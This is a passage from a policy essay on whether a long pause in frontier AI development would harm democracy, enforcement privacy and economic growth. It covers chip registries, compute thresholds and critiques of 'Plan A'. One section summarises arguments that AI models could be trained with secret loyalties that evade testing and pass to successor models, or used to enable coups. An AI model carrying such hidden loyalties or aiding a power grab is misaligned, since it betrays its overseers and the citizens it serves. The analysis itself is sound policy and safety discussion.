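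The current cases fit both accounts. Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 were democracies when it began, and 15 of those have already become autocracies. Nord and colleagues conclude that a democracy that starts to decline is more likely to break down than to survive, which is a bit too strong because the list of declining countries leaves out those that have recovered. Brazil, Poland, Guatemala, Botswana and Lesotho all stopped declining before democracy broke down. But eight of the 13 countries on the list that are still democracies joined it only this year or last, and some of them may still break down.

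Most of the current recoveries began when the government lost an election. Voters removed Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil in 2022 and the Law and Justice party in Poland in 2023. Mauritius had slipped just into autocracy when its opposition won in 2024, and V-Dem counts it as a democracy again. Full recovery takes longer, and Poland was still below its 2015 score two years after the change of government. In Zambia, the new government has itself begun attacking the press, and the country has fallen back into autocracy.

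A pause long enough for two or three elections gives a declining democracy two or three chances to recover, as long as the opposition can still win.

### Two rates and a long wait

A simple model shows why recovery matters more the longer a pause lasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a country is always either democratic or undemocratic. Each year a democracy has a 2% chance of breaking down, and an undemocratic country has a 5% chance of becoming democratic. If b is the yearly chance of breakdown and r the yearly chance of recovery, a country that starts as a democracy will be undemocratic after t years with probability

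b/(b + r) × [1 − (1 − b − r)^t]

The table gives the chance that the country is undemocratic at the end of the wait.

| Length of wait | Starts democratic, no recovery possible | Starts democratic, 5% recovery | Starts undemocratic, 5% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 4% | 90% |
| 10 years | 18% | 15% | 63% |
| 30 years | 45% | 25% | 37% |

The possibility of recovery lowers the risk for a democracy by only about three percentage points over ten years, but by about 20 points over 30 years. If the pause never ended, the risk would settle at 0.02/0.07, or about 29%, regardless of where the country started.

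Whether waiting is good or bad for a country depends on where it starts, because a healthy democracy has more time to go wrong and an undemocratic country has more time to improve. Someone who thinks American democracy is sound should worry about what ten more years could do to it, while someone who thinks it has already gone badly wrong has a reason to want the most dangerous AI to arrive under a later government.

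The rates are invented, but Freedom House's figures give some idea of how realistic they are. Of the 87 countries it rated Free in 2005, 76 have stayed Free ever since, a loss of about 0.7% a year. Weaker democracies did much worse. Of the 59 countries rated Partly Free in 2005, only nine have risen to Free, while 19 have dropped to Not Free, about as many as a yearly risk of 2% would produce.

The 5% recovery rate is probably too hopeful for countries with entrenched autocrats. About 71% of the countries that were Not Free in 2005 are still Not Free, so only about 1.7% left that group each year, and many of them probably got no further than Partly Free. If 0.7% of democracies break down each year and 1.7% of autocracies recover, a democracy would have about a 6% chance of being undemocratic after ten years and 15% after 30. These rates come from categories that don't quite match, since a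 country can lose its Free rating without becoming an autocracy. Still, the estimate suggests that a ten-year wait would pose a modest risk to an established democracy and a larger one to a fragile democracy.

Real countries don't decline and recover at fixed rates. Recovery seems to be most likely early, before a new ruler has replaced the judges and bought the newspapers. Democracy also tends to weaken in many countries at once, as it has since about 2010, so a pause could begin or end during such a period.

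The model also doesn't cover what happens after the restart. Until then, an undemocratic government can lose an election, split, or face soldiers who refuse to shoot. If superintelligence lets a government rule without other people's support, the recovery rate could fall close to zero, and whatever kind of government a country had in the year of the restart might become permanent. This is the main reason that year matters, and it means that a lapse that would normally be temporary and do limited damage could become permanent too.

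In the table, a democracy has a 4% chance of reaching this point under an undemocratic government after a two-year race, and a 15% chance after a ten-year pause. Supporters of a pause should accept that it carries roughly this kind of risk. But the comparison assumes that the race would not change the 2% annual risk of breakdown, and there are good reasons to think it would.

### What a race could do to democracy

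Coups have always needed a lot of people. A general has to persuade officers, and an elected leader who wants to rule alone needs police, tax officials and prosecutors to go along. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

- **AI that is openly loyal to a leader.** If AI systems and robots replace soldiers and officials, and their designers have built them to obey the person at the top, nobody is left to refuse an illegal order.
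- **Secret loyalties.** Somebody at an AI company could train a model to serve them while it behaves normally in tests. If companies use that model to build its successors, the loyalty could pass to later models, including ones that armed forces buy.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in one company or government could have AI much better than everybody else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use it before others catch up.

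All three become more dangerous when progress is fast. Armies that fear falling behind will install systems before thoroughly checking them, and a company whose AI does its own research could get far ahead of its rivals within months. No coup of this kind has happened, and the argument depends on AI that can replace human staff almost completely. Today's models can't run an army, but some parts of the argument apply to less capable AI. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an informal essay, points out that AI agents ordered to go after a government's opponents would not leak, blow the whistle or resign. It also notes that executive branches have been quicker to adopt AI than legislatures or courts, so the bodies meant to check a government may not keep up with it.

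Democracy could also weaken without anybody planning it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, work, serve in the army and can bring a country to a halt by striking. If AI does nearly all the work and companies that run on AI pay nearly all the taxes, a government loses much less by ignoring voters. People would also lose influence over business and culture as firms stop needing human workers and AI produces more of what people read and watch. These changes would reinforce one another. For example, companies with few human staff would lobby for laws that suit them, and governments competing with other countries would have reasons to agree.

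In the interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo shares this worry. He thinks governments will have less reason to care about citizens who are, in the interview's words, "just mouths to feed". *It's 2030 and we fucked up* is less pessimistic about the economic side. It argues that mass hardship would force a response as long as the country is still a democracy, because dislike of AI already unites American voters on both sides. That is right as long as votes decide who holds power. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when elections continue but those in charge have little to fear from them.

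Countries that live off oil give a rough idea of how this might go, because their governments can also fund themselves without taxing people much. Several Gulf monarchies have used the money to stay in power without elections that could remove them, and Saudi Arabia is now among the lowest-scoring countries in the V-Dem index. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found its oil in 1969, and it is now among the three highest. A few countries are weak evidence, and scholars disagree about how much oil harms democracy, if at all. But the contrast suggests that institutions matter most when they are in place before the money arrives.

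Some supporters of a pause go further and claim that superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default, even if developers solved the alignment problem. They argue that individual rights last because power is spread evenly enough that not even the strongest person can overcome everyone else. A group that controlled superintelligence could do so, and everyone else would then keep their civil liberties only as long as that group allowed it.

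The obvious solution is to give many people comparable AI. Suppose each generation of AI were only slightly better than the last, and everybody received it before work on the next one began. A company that kept a new model to itself would then face the combined strength of everyone who had the previous one. This might work, but it requires slow progress and a way to detect cheating, so it needs much the same international agreement as a capped slowdown. It also assumes that defence is at least as easy as attack, which may be false for biological weapons.

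The claim that democracy would end by default is plausible if a race produces one clear winner within months, but less so if several companies in several countries finish at about the same time and their governments still work. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either outcome. But even a 15% chance that a race ends democracy in the leading country would exceed the 11-point loss from the ten-year wait in the illustration. The 2% figure behind that loss would have to be much too low for racing to be the safer choice for democracy.

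A pause avoids these dangers only while it lasts, and how well it does so depends on how capable AI is when the pause begins. If AI were held at its late-2026 level, governments would still need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, so citizens would keep most of their bargaining power. Plan A's pause comes after AI has matched human experts and most Americans have stopped working. As safeguards, the plan gives citizens an income from the proceeds of AI, has companies publish how they train their models and what values they put into them, and relies on several firms in several countries having equally good systems, so that no single firm can quietly use its AI to swing elections.

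These measures are sensible, but democracy would depend on them for five years. A government that no longer needed its people's work could decide to cut their income or stop the publication of training methods, and people couldn't threaten to strike in response. An early freeze looks considerably safer for political institutions than a late one.

### What could institutions build in the time?

Ten years sounds like plenty of time for lawmakers to catch up, but the record is mixed. Congress passed a law putting American nuclear technology under civilian control within a year of Hiroshima. International control took much longer:

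| Step | Years after 1945 |
|---|---|
| Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (1957) | 12 |
| Treaty banning most nuclear tests (1963) | 18 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty in force (1970) | 25 |
| US and Soviet inspectors at each other's missile sites (after a 1987 treaty) | 42 |

The European Union was faster with AI, even though the technology changed while it was legislating. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal had hardly considered. The Act came into force in August 2024, with most of its duties applying later. A functioning legislature can therefore probably pass a major law in three or four years, and during a pause it would not have to rewrite the law halfway through. A decade is enough to pass a law, set up an agency to enforce it,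 and make a round of corrections. It may be too short to build a new international institution, although a verified agreement to pause would already have created one.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up* suggests what such laws might do. It proposes using AI to watch the government rather than relying on AI systems to refuse bad orders. It argues that an AI working inside a secret government network rarely has enough information to recognise a power grab, and that nobody elected it to decide. An AI inspector can read every document, so officials can't hide wrongdoing in a mass of paperwork, and its owners can erase its memory afterwards, which makes it safer to show it classified files. For this oversight to work, courts, legislatures, journalists and ordinary citizens would all need access to strong models.

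A pause would give the people who oversee a government's use of AI time to catch up. A government that buys each new model first stays ahead of them as long as models keep improving. During a long pause, a parliamentary committee would catch up even if it took four years to hire engineers and get its own system working. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want audits that can find secret loyalties in AI systems and rules that stop government AI from helping anyone break the law. Inspectors could use the pause to develop both on existing models, though they might have to start again if the models built afterward work differently.

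Much depends on how such checks start. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares fifty older arrangements for keeping powerful people or dangerous systems under control, including football referees, the automatic halts that stop trading when share prices move too fast, and the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota line stop production. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Banking supervision, for instance, started as an agreement among the banks and became legally binding only later. The study covers arrangements that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many similar rules failed. But it gives governments and companies a reason to adopt single rules before they agree on a complete system.

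Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to name a person responsible for each important decision, give an outside supervisor the power to stop work, and publish how long they take to build a system and how long others need to check it. They don't ask anyone to slow down. A pause would help with the last of these, because building would nearly stop while checking continued.

The supervisor's power to stop work is more of a problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. During a long pause, there would be no frontier training to stop. An agency could practise on smaller models, as armies practise in peacetime. Otherwise, its staff could face their first real decision at the restart, with no experience of refusing anyone powerful.

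Time alone doesn't produce reform. The nuclear test ban came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that fright probably did more to bring it about than the previous 17 years had. A pause might instead make AI feel like a problem already dealt with. The US Congress, the legislature that matters most, is also in poor condition. Nord and colleagues count 49 laws that Congress passed in 2025, almost all of them on minor issues, against 225 executive orders from the president. Freedom House lists the longest government shutdown in American history among that year's failures. A Congress like this could easily let ten years pass without reform.

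Governments could reduce that risk by writing the reforms into the agreement that starts the pause, when public attention is highest. The agreement could, for example, forbid any rise in the ceiling until each country's legislature has its own technical staff and has voted on the restart. That would do little in China, where the legislature doesn't oppose the leadership, and a determined American president might get around it. It would also add to the powers that governments acquire to run a pause, and some of those powers could damage democracy.

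Whether a pause leaves democracy stronger therefore depends mainly on how capable AI is when the pause begins and whether governments build the new checks in the first few years. A ten-year pause near today's level that begins with these reforms would probably leave the United States better able to govern superintelligence than a race would, even though things could go wrong during those ten years. The case for a 30-year pause is weaker because the risk of ending it under a bad government keeps rising, while most of the useful laws could be in place within the first ten years.

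## Would enforcing a long pause give governments dangerous powers?

To enforce a pause, a government has to know what other people's computers are doing. At present only large, expensive clusters of chips can train a frontier model, so most citizens would never be inspected. If a desktop computer became enough, governments would have to monitor computers in people's homes. The danger of these powers therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and how much AI methods improve in the meantime.

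### What enforcement requires

To enforce a pause, governments would first have to find the chips. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues gives each country 120 days to locate every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Governments would keep a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

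This is feasible because few companies make the hardware. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of their main processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any data centre with 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Police would have to rely on sales records, interviews and tip-offs to find these smallest sites.

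Plan A has a similar registry. Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) describes a system in which chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register with the government and submit to inspections. Anyone who wanted to resell chips would need permission. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed to run. Eventually, either the United States or China would be able to halt the chips remotely.

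Inspectors also have to check what the chips are doing. Under the draft treaty, they could use cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun a sample of declared work to see whether it gives the same result. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A developer planning a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data, which might include health records or trade secrets. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The limit would be lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for further training of models that existed before the treaty, because the weights of many large models are already public and nobody can recall them.

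The draft treaty would restrict research on better ways of training general-purpose models, on spreading training across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and prohibit the rest. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing the prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors inside some organisations.

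These research limits come closer to censorship than any other part of the treaty. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a US precedent. It makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. It might have ruled on the question after the government tried in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

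Plan A proposes nearly the opposite. It would make almost all frontier research public, so that anybody could check whether companies were following the rules, while keeping the models' weights secret. Officials would have less reason to police what researchers write. But anyone who wanted to cheat could also learn new methods, so enforcement would depend more on the limits on hardware.

Finally, members of the MIRI treaty would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that refuse to take part. Given credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Except in emergencies, the member would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would also have to explain the attack publicly, and could not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The United States and China would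 be the first members of the council that runs the treaty, and inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of both. Each could therefore block an inspection of itself, which no other country could do.

### Why the rules would get stricter

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods have cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP in ten years, a reduction of about 59,000-fold (3^10). If the pause slowed progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same capability would take about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a reduction of about 58-fold (1.5^10).

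According to the treaty's figures, sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly 10^15 operations per second for each chip.

| | Compute needed | Hardware | Who would have to be watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,200 H100s for 100 days | Owners of data centres |
| After ten years at 1.5-fold a year | 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP | About 20 H100s for 100 days | Any firm, university department or rich individual with about $600,000 to spend on chips |
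| After ten years at threefold a year | 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP | One H100 for two days | Anyone with a single AI chip, and many people with gaming computers |

A gaming graphics card a tenth as fast as an H100 would need about three weeks for the last of these.

Governments would also have to lower the limit on unregistered chips to keep catching the same capabilities as methods improved. At a threefold improvement each year, the limit would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. At the slower rate, it would reach one chip after about seven years.

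Companies have already released models trained with 10^25 FLOP, so nobody needs to contain the capabilities available at that scale today. Enforcement depends on how much compute a dangerous model would take, which nobody knows. If it would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, and training became three times as efficient each year, then after ten years about 20 H100s could train it in 100 days. Police all over the world would have to look for clusters that fit in a cupboard. If efficiency grew 1.5-fold each year instead, training the model in 100 days would still take about 20,000 H100s after ten years, and intelligence agencies could probably find a site of that size.

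Slowing research therefore helps greatly to keep enforcement out of private life, but it requires governments to watch researchers instead. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could keep track of a group that small. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. If small groups with ordinary computers could make important discoveries, governments could no longer rely on watching the few thousand people at the leading companies.

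The 1.5-fold rate is only an illustration. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because money and talent would go elsewhere and researchers would have fewer large clusters to test ideas on. But an average rate can hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, according to the same estimate.

Officials would also have their own reasons to tighten the rules. An official who wrongly relaxed a limit would take the blame for a catastrophe, while one who made it needlessly strict would mostly hear complaints from researchers. The draft treaty lets the head of its technical body change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, though the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues already mention that the limit of 16 chips may need to fall to eight.

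### Does a lasting ban need a police state?

Belrose and Barnett, who both opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, thought pressures like these could end in tyranny. Barnett was writing about a ban with no end date. He argued that more people become able to break such a ban as methods improve, and that it fails as soon as one of them succeeds, so only something like a worldwide police state could keep enforcing it. He was much less worried about shorter periods. He thought a gradual build-up of ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, and he was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm.

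One participant said that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely. Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's people already live in closed autocracies, and that political organisation has grown over history from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. The first point shows that harsh government is common, but not that one government could rule everybody. The second falls far short of showing that a pause would create such a government.

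Belrose roughly estimated a 30% to 40% chance of tyranny if a global pause worked, compared with a 1% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals. Her conclusion hardly depends on the 1% to 2% figure. Even if the risk from AI were 20%, as Alexander estimated that year, and a pause removed all of it, a 35% chance of permanent tyranny would be a bad exchange for anyone who thinks such tyranny is about as bad as extinction.

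The argument therefore rests on the 30% to 40% figure, which is hard to defend. Belrose reached it by assuming that a pause would very probably need a global government to enforce it. Manheim asked whether she meant a new world body with its own military powers or a standard treaty with inspections, which would carry very different risks. Belrose gave the treaty a small chance of being enough.

Barnett's critic also argued that people and states would almost certainly prefer no pause to totalitarian rule. That seems right for democracies, where a pause would probably lose support and collapse if it came to depend on searching homes. The argument is less reassuring about a government that wanted the extra powers anyway and used the pause as an excuse.

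### Technologies that ordinary regulation held back

Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher who has studied technologies that people chose not to pursue, thinks the most likely result of stopping AI is much less dramatic. He compares it to nuclear power. No American nuclear plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding rules until new plants were no longer worth building. Someone told in 1978 that this would happen might have guessed that the cause would be a nuclear war, an economic collapse or an all-powerful world authority. In 1973 the US government expected nuclear power to supply 56% of the country's electricity by 2000, but it has supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Heninger accepts that this probably slowed economic growth, but the rest of society carried on as before.

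He gives several other examples:

- Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research into geoengineering, which would deliberately alter the climate, although no law explicitly forbids it.
- Regulators have almost eliminated trials that infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine.
- Only one researcher, in China, has produced genetically modified people, and the authorities arrested him.
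- No country openly has a biological weapons programme, though the Soviet Union signed a treaty against such weapons and went on developing them.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, is the closest precedent for a treaty on pausing AI. Under it, the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with inspectors, some 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals, and it does so without governing anyone. India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb without joining, and North Korea joined and then left. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could have built them.

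These cases show that governments can restrict a technology for decades without becoming police states. They are weaker precedents for AI, because most of them involve something that stayed expensive or that few people wanted. A nuclear bomb still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes an industrial plant. Regulation had made nuclear power stations a bad investment, so no company would build one in secret, but secretly building a more capable AI could be extremely profitable.

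Gene editing is a better test. The tools have become cheap, but law and professional disapproval have mostly stopped people from using them to make genetically modified babies. However, few people want to do this, and a single violation does limited damage. Nuclear non-proliferation has also lasted despite four failures. Scher and colleagues, however, believe that nobody can ever be allowed to build superintelligence, and preventing every violation requires much closer supervision than keeping violations rare.

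Encryption is a less encouraging example. The United States controlled it as a military technology until 1996, which Scher and colleagues treat as a precedent for restricting research. But by then strong encryption software had already spread across the internet. Software is hard to control once anyone can copy it and run it on an ordinary computer.

Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules with the American rules for Xanax, an anxiety drug. Factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspections. This annoys doctors and causes occasional shortages, but it hasn't created a dystopia. He estimates that Plan A would move chipmaking from around the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile for annoying regulation. He also mentions cocaine, whose prohibition led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels.

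AI chips are at present much more like Xanax, which a modest number of companies make and patients can get legally, than like cocaine, which criminals make in hidden places and sell to people who have no legal supply. If a few dozen chips could train a dangerous and valuable model, enforcement would start to look more like the war on drugs.

Ordinary consumer devices would take longer to become a problem. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model today would require linking 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices looked likely to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan would limit production through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. The 5% to 10% estimate is for frontier-scale training with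 present methods, so better methods would make these devices a problem sooner.

Heninger is probably right that something like ordinary regulation would be enough to enforce a pause of about ten years, as long as research slowed sharply and dangerous capabilities were still some way off. His 50-year examples are weaker evidence about a longer pause. Even at the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, 30 years of progress would cut the compute needed about 190,000-fold, more than ten years of progress at the faster rate would. Barnett's worry becomes much more serious over such a period, though getting from small illegal clusters to a world police state would still take a long chain of bad decisions.

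### Could Plan A turn authoritarian?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn liked Plan A's public access to research but thought the plan would give governments too much power with too few rules. Plan A explains in detail how the United States and China could each cripple the other's computing power, but says very little about how they would decide what to allow. In the scenario, governments settle disagreements over training methods by bargaining, and powerful countries have more influence. 1a3orn objects that nations usually sign agreements to limit what countries can decide by raw power. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure for settling trade disputes.

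The plan relies on the threat that a country that destroys the other's computing power will lose its own. 1a3orn thinks this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other would see it. Evidence of a dangerous AI project would more likely come from a panel of experts who disagreed. A government might also trigger the mutual destruction for an unrelated reason, such as believing that its economy could manage without the chips better than the other country's could.

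One of Plan A's authors answered that they had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that even case-by-case bargaining would improve on the present if the research were public and neither country could race ahead. That is a fair defence of Plan A against an uncontrolled race, but it doesn't answer the objection, because officials could still shut down much of the economy without agreed rules about when they may do so.

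1a3orn's other complaint is that Plan A would let governments easily read almost anything people send to an AI. The plan would attach taps to data-centre networks so that inspectors could verify what the chips were doing, and governments could use those taps for surveillance. The plan provides for some services that keep no record of conversations, but it caps the fully private ones at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide. Up to 100 million H100 equivalents could run with a weaker privacy guarantee, and up to 100 billion with none. If all three reached their caps, full privacy would cover about a millionth of the computing power.

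People who care about privacy can currently download a model whose weights are public and run it on their own machines. Plan A would ban training new models of this kind after 2030. 1a3orn thinks governments could also easily drop the privacy promise. The threat to each country's chips is meant to make it obey the limits on AI development, but nothing comparable would make it respect its citizens' privacy.

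Séb Krier, who has worked on policy for the British government, made a similar criticism. He said that the inspections were designed to catch countries that break the deal and would not prevent governments from abusing their powers. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes this criticism and replies that the American government already has enormous power over AI. It can take control of a company under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It can also use export controls to stop a company from selling a model, and look inside data centres. The response argues that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments could see the code that trains the most important AI systems.

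In the discussion of 1a3orn's essay, the author who had defended the bargaining also said the plan would still work fairly well if it dropped the open-weights ban and allowed far more private use. He expected surveillance to be worse in most futures without a deal, because fewer companies and countries would have the best AI. He made an exception for Plan S, the full shutdown.

Public research would make some abuses harder, particularly secret training that made a model loyal to one person. But publishing a model's training code would not stop an official from reading somebody's conversations with it. A government with a permanent connection to the data centre is also different from one that has to demand records from a company. Alexander points out that users already have little privacy. OpenAI staff debated whether to tell the police about the ChatGPT account of a person who went on to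 kill eight people in Canada. Users' limited privacy is a reason to want better protection whether or not there is a pause.

Another critic argued more generally that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar plan that leaves it with the governments in charge, and that those governments would prefer the second plan. Alexander partly agrees, and thinks a less idealistic government could pass the ban on open weights but leave out the rule that companies must publish their methods.

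An early freeze would need less surveillance than Plan A's later stages. If the models in use are harmless enough, inspectors only need to tell training from inference, and they could often do this without reading anything. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow inference. Once models are capable enough to help build weapons or superintelligence, inspectors also have to worry about what people ask them to do. Scher and colleagues give the more invasive controls this would require as a reason to stop before that point.

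### Limiting the powers

Governments could make abuse less likely by writing limits into the laws that create these powers. A narrow law would let inspectors count chips and measure what the chips are doing, but forbid them from reading users' messages. It would also bar the police and tax authorities from using the inspectors' data for other purposes. The ban on research is harder to keep narrow, because the draft treaty lets the technical body that enforces the ban also propose changes to what it covers. A national legislature could insist on voting before any extension took effect in its country.

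People affected by the rules need a court that can overrule the regulator. A researcher might want to challenge a ban on publishing, or a company might want to contest the loss of its chips. Krier quotes Plan A as suggesting that courts could act as a backstop if a regulator did a bad job. Courts work best when they hear both sides in public. After the attacks of September 2001, a secret American court repeatedly approved the collection of records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and two years later an ordinary appeals court found it illegal and Congress ended it.

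Expiry dates have a mixed record. The legal provision behind the phone-records programme lapsed in 2020, when Congress failed to renew it. But in 2012, 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed a broader power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Under the draft treaty, the council needs a consensus to change a rule, so the United States or China alone could keep a rule in place indefinitely. With an expiry date, the rule would end unless both wanted to keep it. Expiry dates make more sense for domestic powers, such as compulsory interviews with researchers, than for the chip register, because a fixed end date for the register would encourage countries to prepare for a race.

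Regular public audits would help legislators decide which powers to renew. Enforcement agencies could publish the number of sites they searched, researchers they interviewed and training runs they refused, and outside auditors could check the figures. These safeguards would do little in China. But the government there already has most of the domestic powers a pause would require, so a pause would probably change less for Chinese citizens than for Americans.

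A law could also set limits on enforcement that only a new vote in the legislature could change. For example, it might bar inspectors from searching for clusters of fewer than 16 chips or entering private homes. If better methods later made small clusters dangerous, legislators would have to choose openly between ending the pause and allowing those searches. Without such limits, officials could make the same choice through a series of technical adjustments that hardly anyone noticed.

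## Would slower growth and fixed market positions harm society?

In a long pause, society would lose whatever wealth newer models would have produced. The stagnation argument is that this loss would also damage politics. If the economy stops growing, one group can gain only what another loses, and voters may become less tolerant and less willing to accept reform. Such a society would be worse prepared for the restart, even if its government had enforced the pause gently.

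In 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he feared a partly economic collapse if AI never came. He described it as "careening towards Venezuela", a country whose economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021. He expected some new technology to transform society before that happened, but he could think of only two that might, AI and genetic enhancement, and he thought genetic enhancement would be even easier to ban. He still accepted short, carefully designed pauses, which he expected to add little to the risk of collapse.

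He was blunter in July 2026, when he introduced Plan A. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that preventing technological progress has historically been one of the worst possible bets. In his view, it causes avoidable poverty and death in small doses, and in large doses it can trap a civilisation in pessimism, paranoia and zero-sum thinking, the belief that one person's gain must be another's loss. He considers that trap almost impossible to escape.

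Critics of the 2023 version replied that the sources Alexander linked to didn't show a collapse coming. One described innovation slowing down, not reversing. Another described cost disease, a side effect of growth in which services such as teaching become more expensive as other industries grow more productive. In a third, on fertility, Alexander himself had argued that the world's population would still be growing slightly in 2100. The critics are right that this is weak evidence for a collapse. But slow growth could make politics nastier without a collapse, and researchers have studied that claim directly.

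### What growth does to politics

The Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman made the best-known case that slower growth harms society in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005). He argues that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. While incomes rise, most people can be ahead of their own past, so they mind less if others are gaining too. When incomes stall, people can feel better off only by comparison with others, and most people can't be ahead of most others. Friedman connects the American civil rights laws of the 1960s with fast growth, and the spread of segregation laws in the late nineteenth century with hard times. He accepts that the 1930s are an exception, because Americans responded to the Depression with the New Deal.

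Recent history has more exceptions to Friedman's theory. India was one of the fastest-growing large economies during the years when V-Dem recorded its democratic decline. Poland's economy was growing well when the Law and Justice party began to take over the courts. Japan's economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its population is shrinking, yet it remains a stable democracy. Friedman could answer that growth only helps if most people share in it, which is plausible but makes his theory harder to test.

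Survey research gives some support to the psychology behind it. *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (2023) surveyed about 20,400 US residents on whether one group's gains come at another's expense, for example between rich and poor, ethnic groups, or citizens and immigrants. It also asked how their parents and grandparents had fared. People whose families had moved up economically were less inclined to zero-sum thinking. In separate international survey data, so were people who had grown up while their country's economy was growing fast.

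These are correlations, and family fortunes leave most of the differences between people unexplained. Zero-sum thinking also doesn't always go with intolerance, since people who think this way tend to want tighter limits on immigration but also tend to support redistribution and affirmative action. The finding about childhood is the most relevant to a pause. If growth shapes people's outlook mainly while they are young, ten slow years would do most of their political damage later, when the children of those years start to vote.

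A sudden crash seems to do damage faster than slow growth. *Going to Extremes* (2016), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, covers more than 800 elections in 20 developed countries between 1870 and 2014. After a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30% on average. Ordinary recessions had no comparable effect.

A badly handled pause could start such a crisis, because investors have paid for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's planned share sale could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises an estimate of the boom needed to justify the AI companies' investment. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by about 170%, and GDP in 2030 would be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher,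 with 5 as the moderate case. An overnight ban on new models would wipe out much of the income investors expect. The losses would be smaller if governments announced the pause well ahead and let data centres keep earning money from existing models.

### An ageing population

Rich countries face slower growth even without a pause, because their populations are ageing. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, and more than half of all countries already have too few births to replace their populations. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected in its *Employment Outlook 2025* that its members would have 52 people over 65 for every 100 of working age in 2060, up from 31 in 2023.

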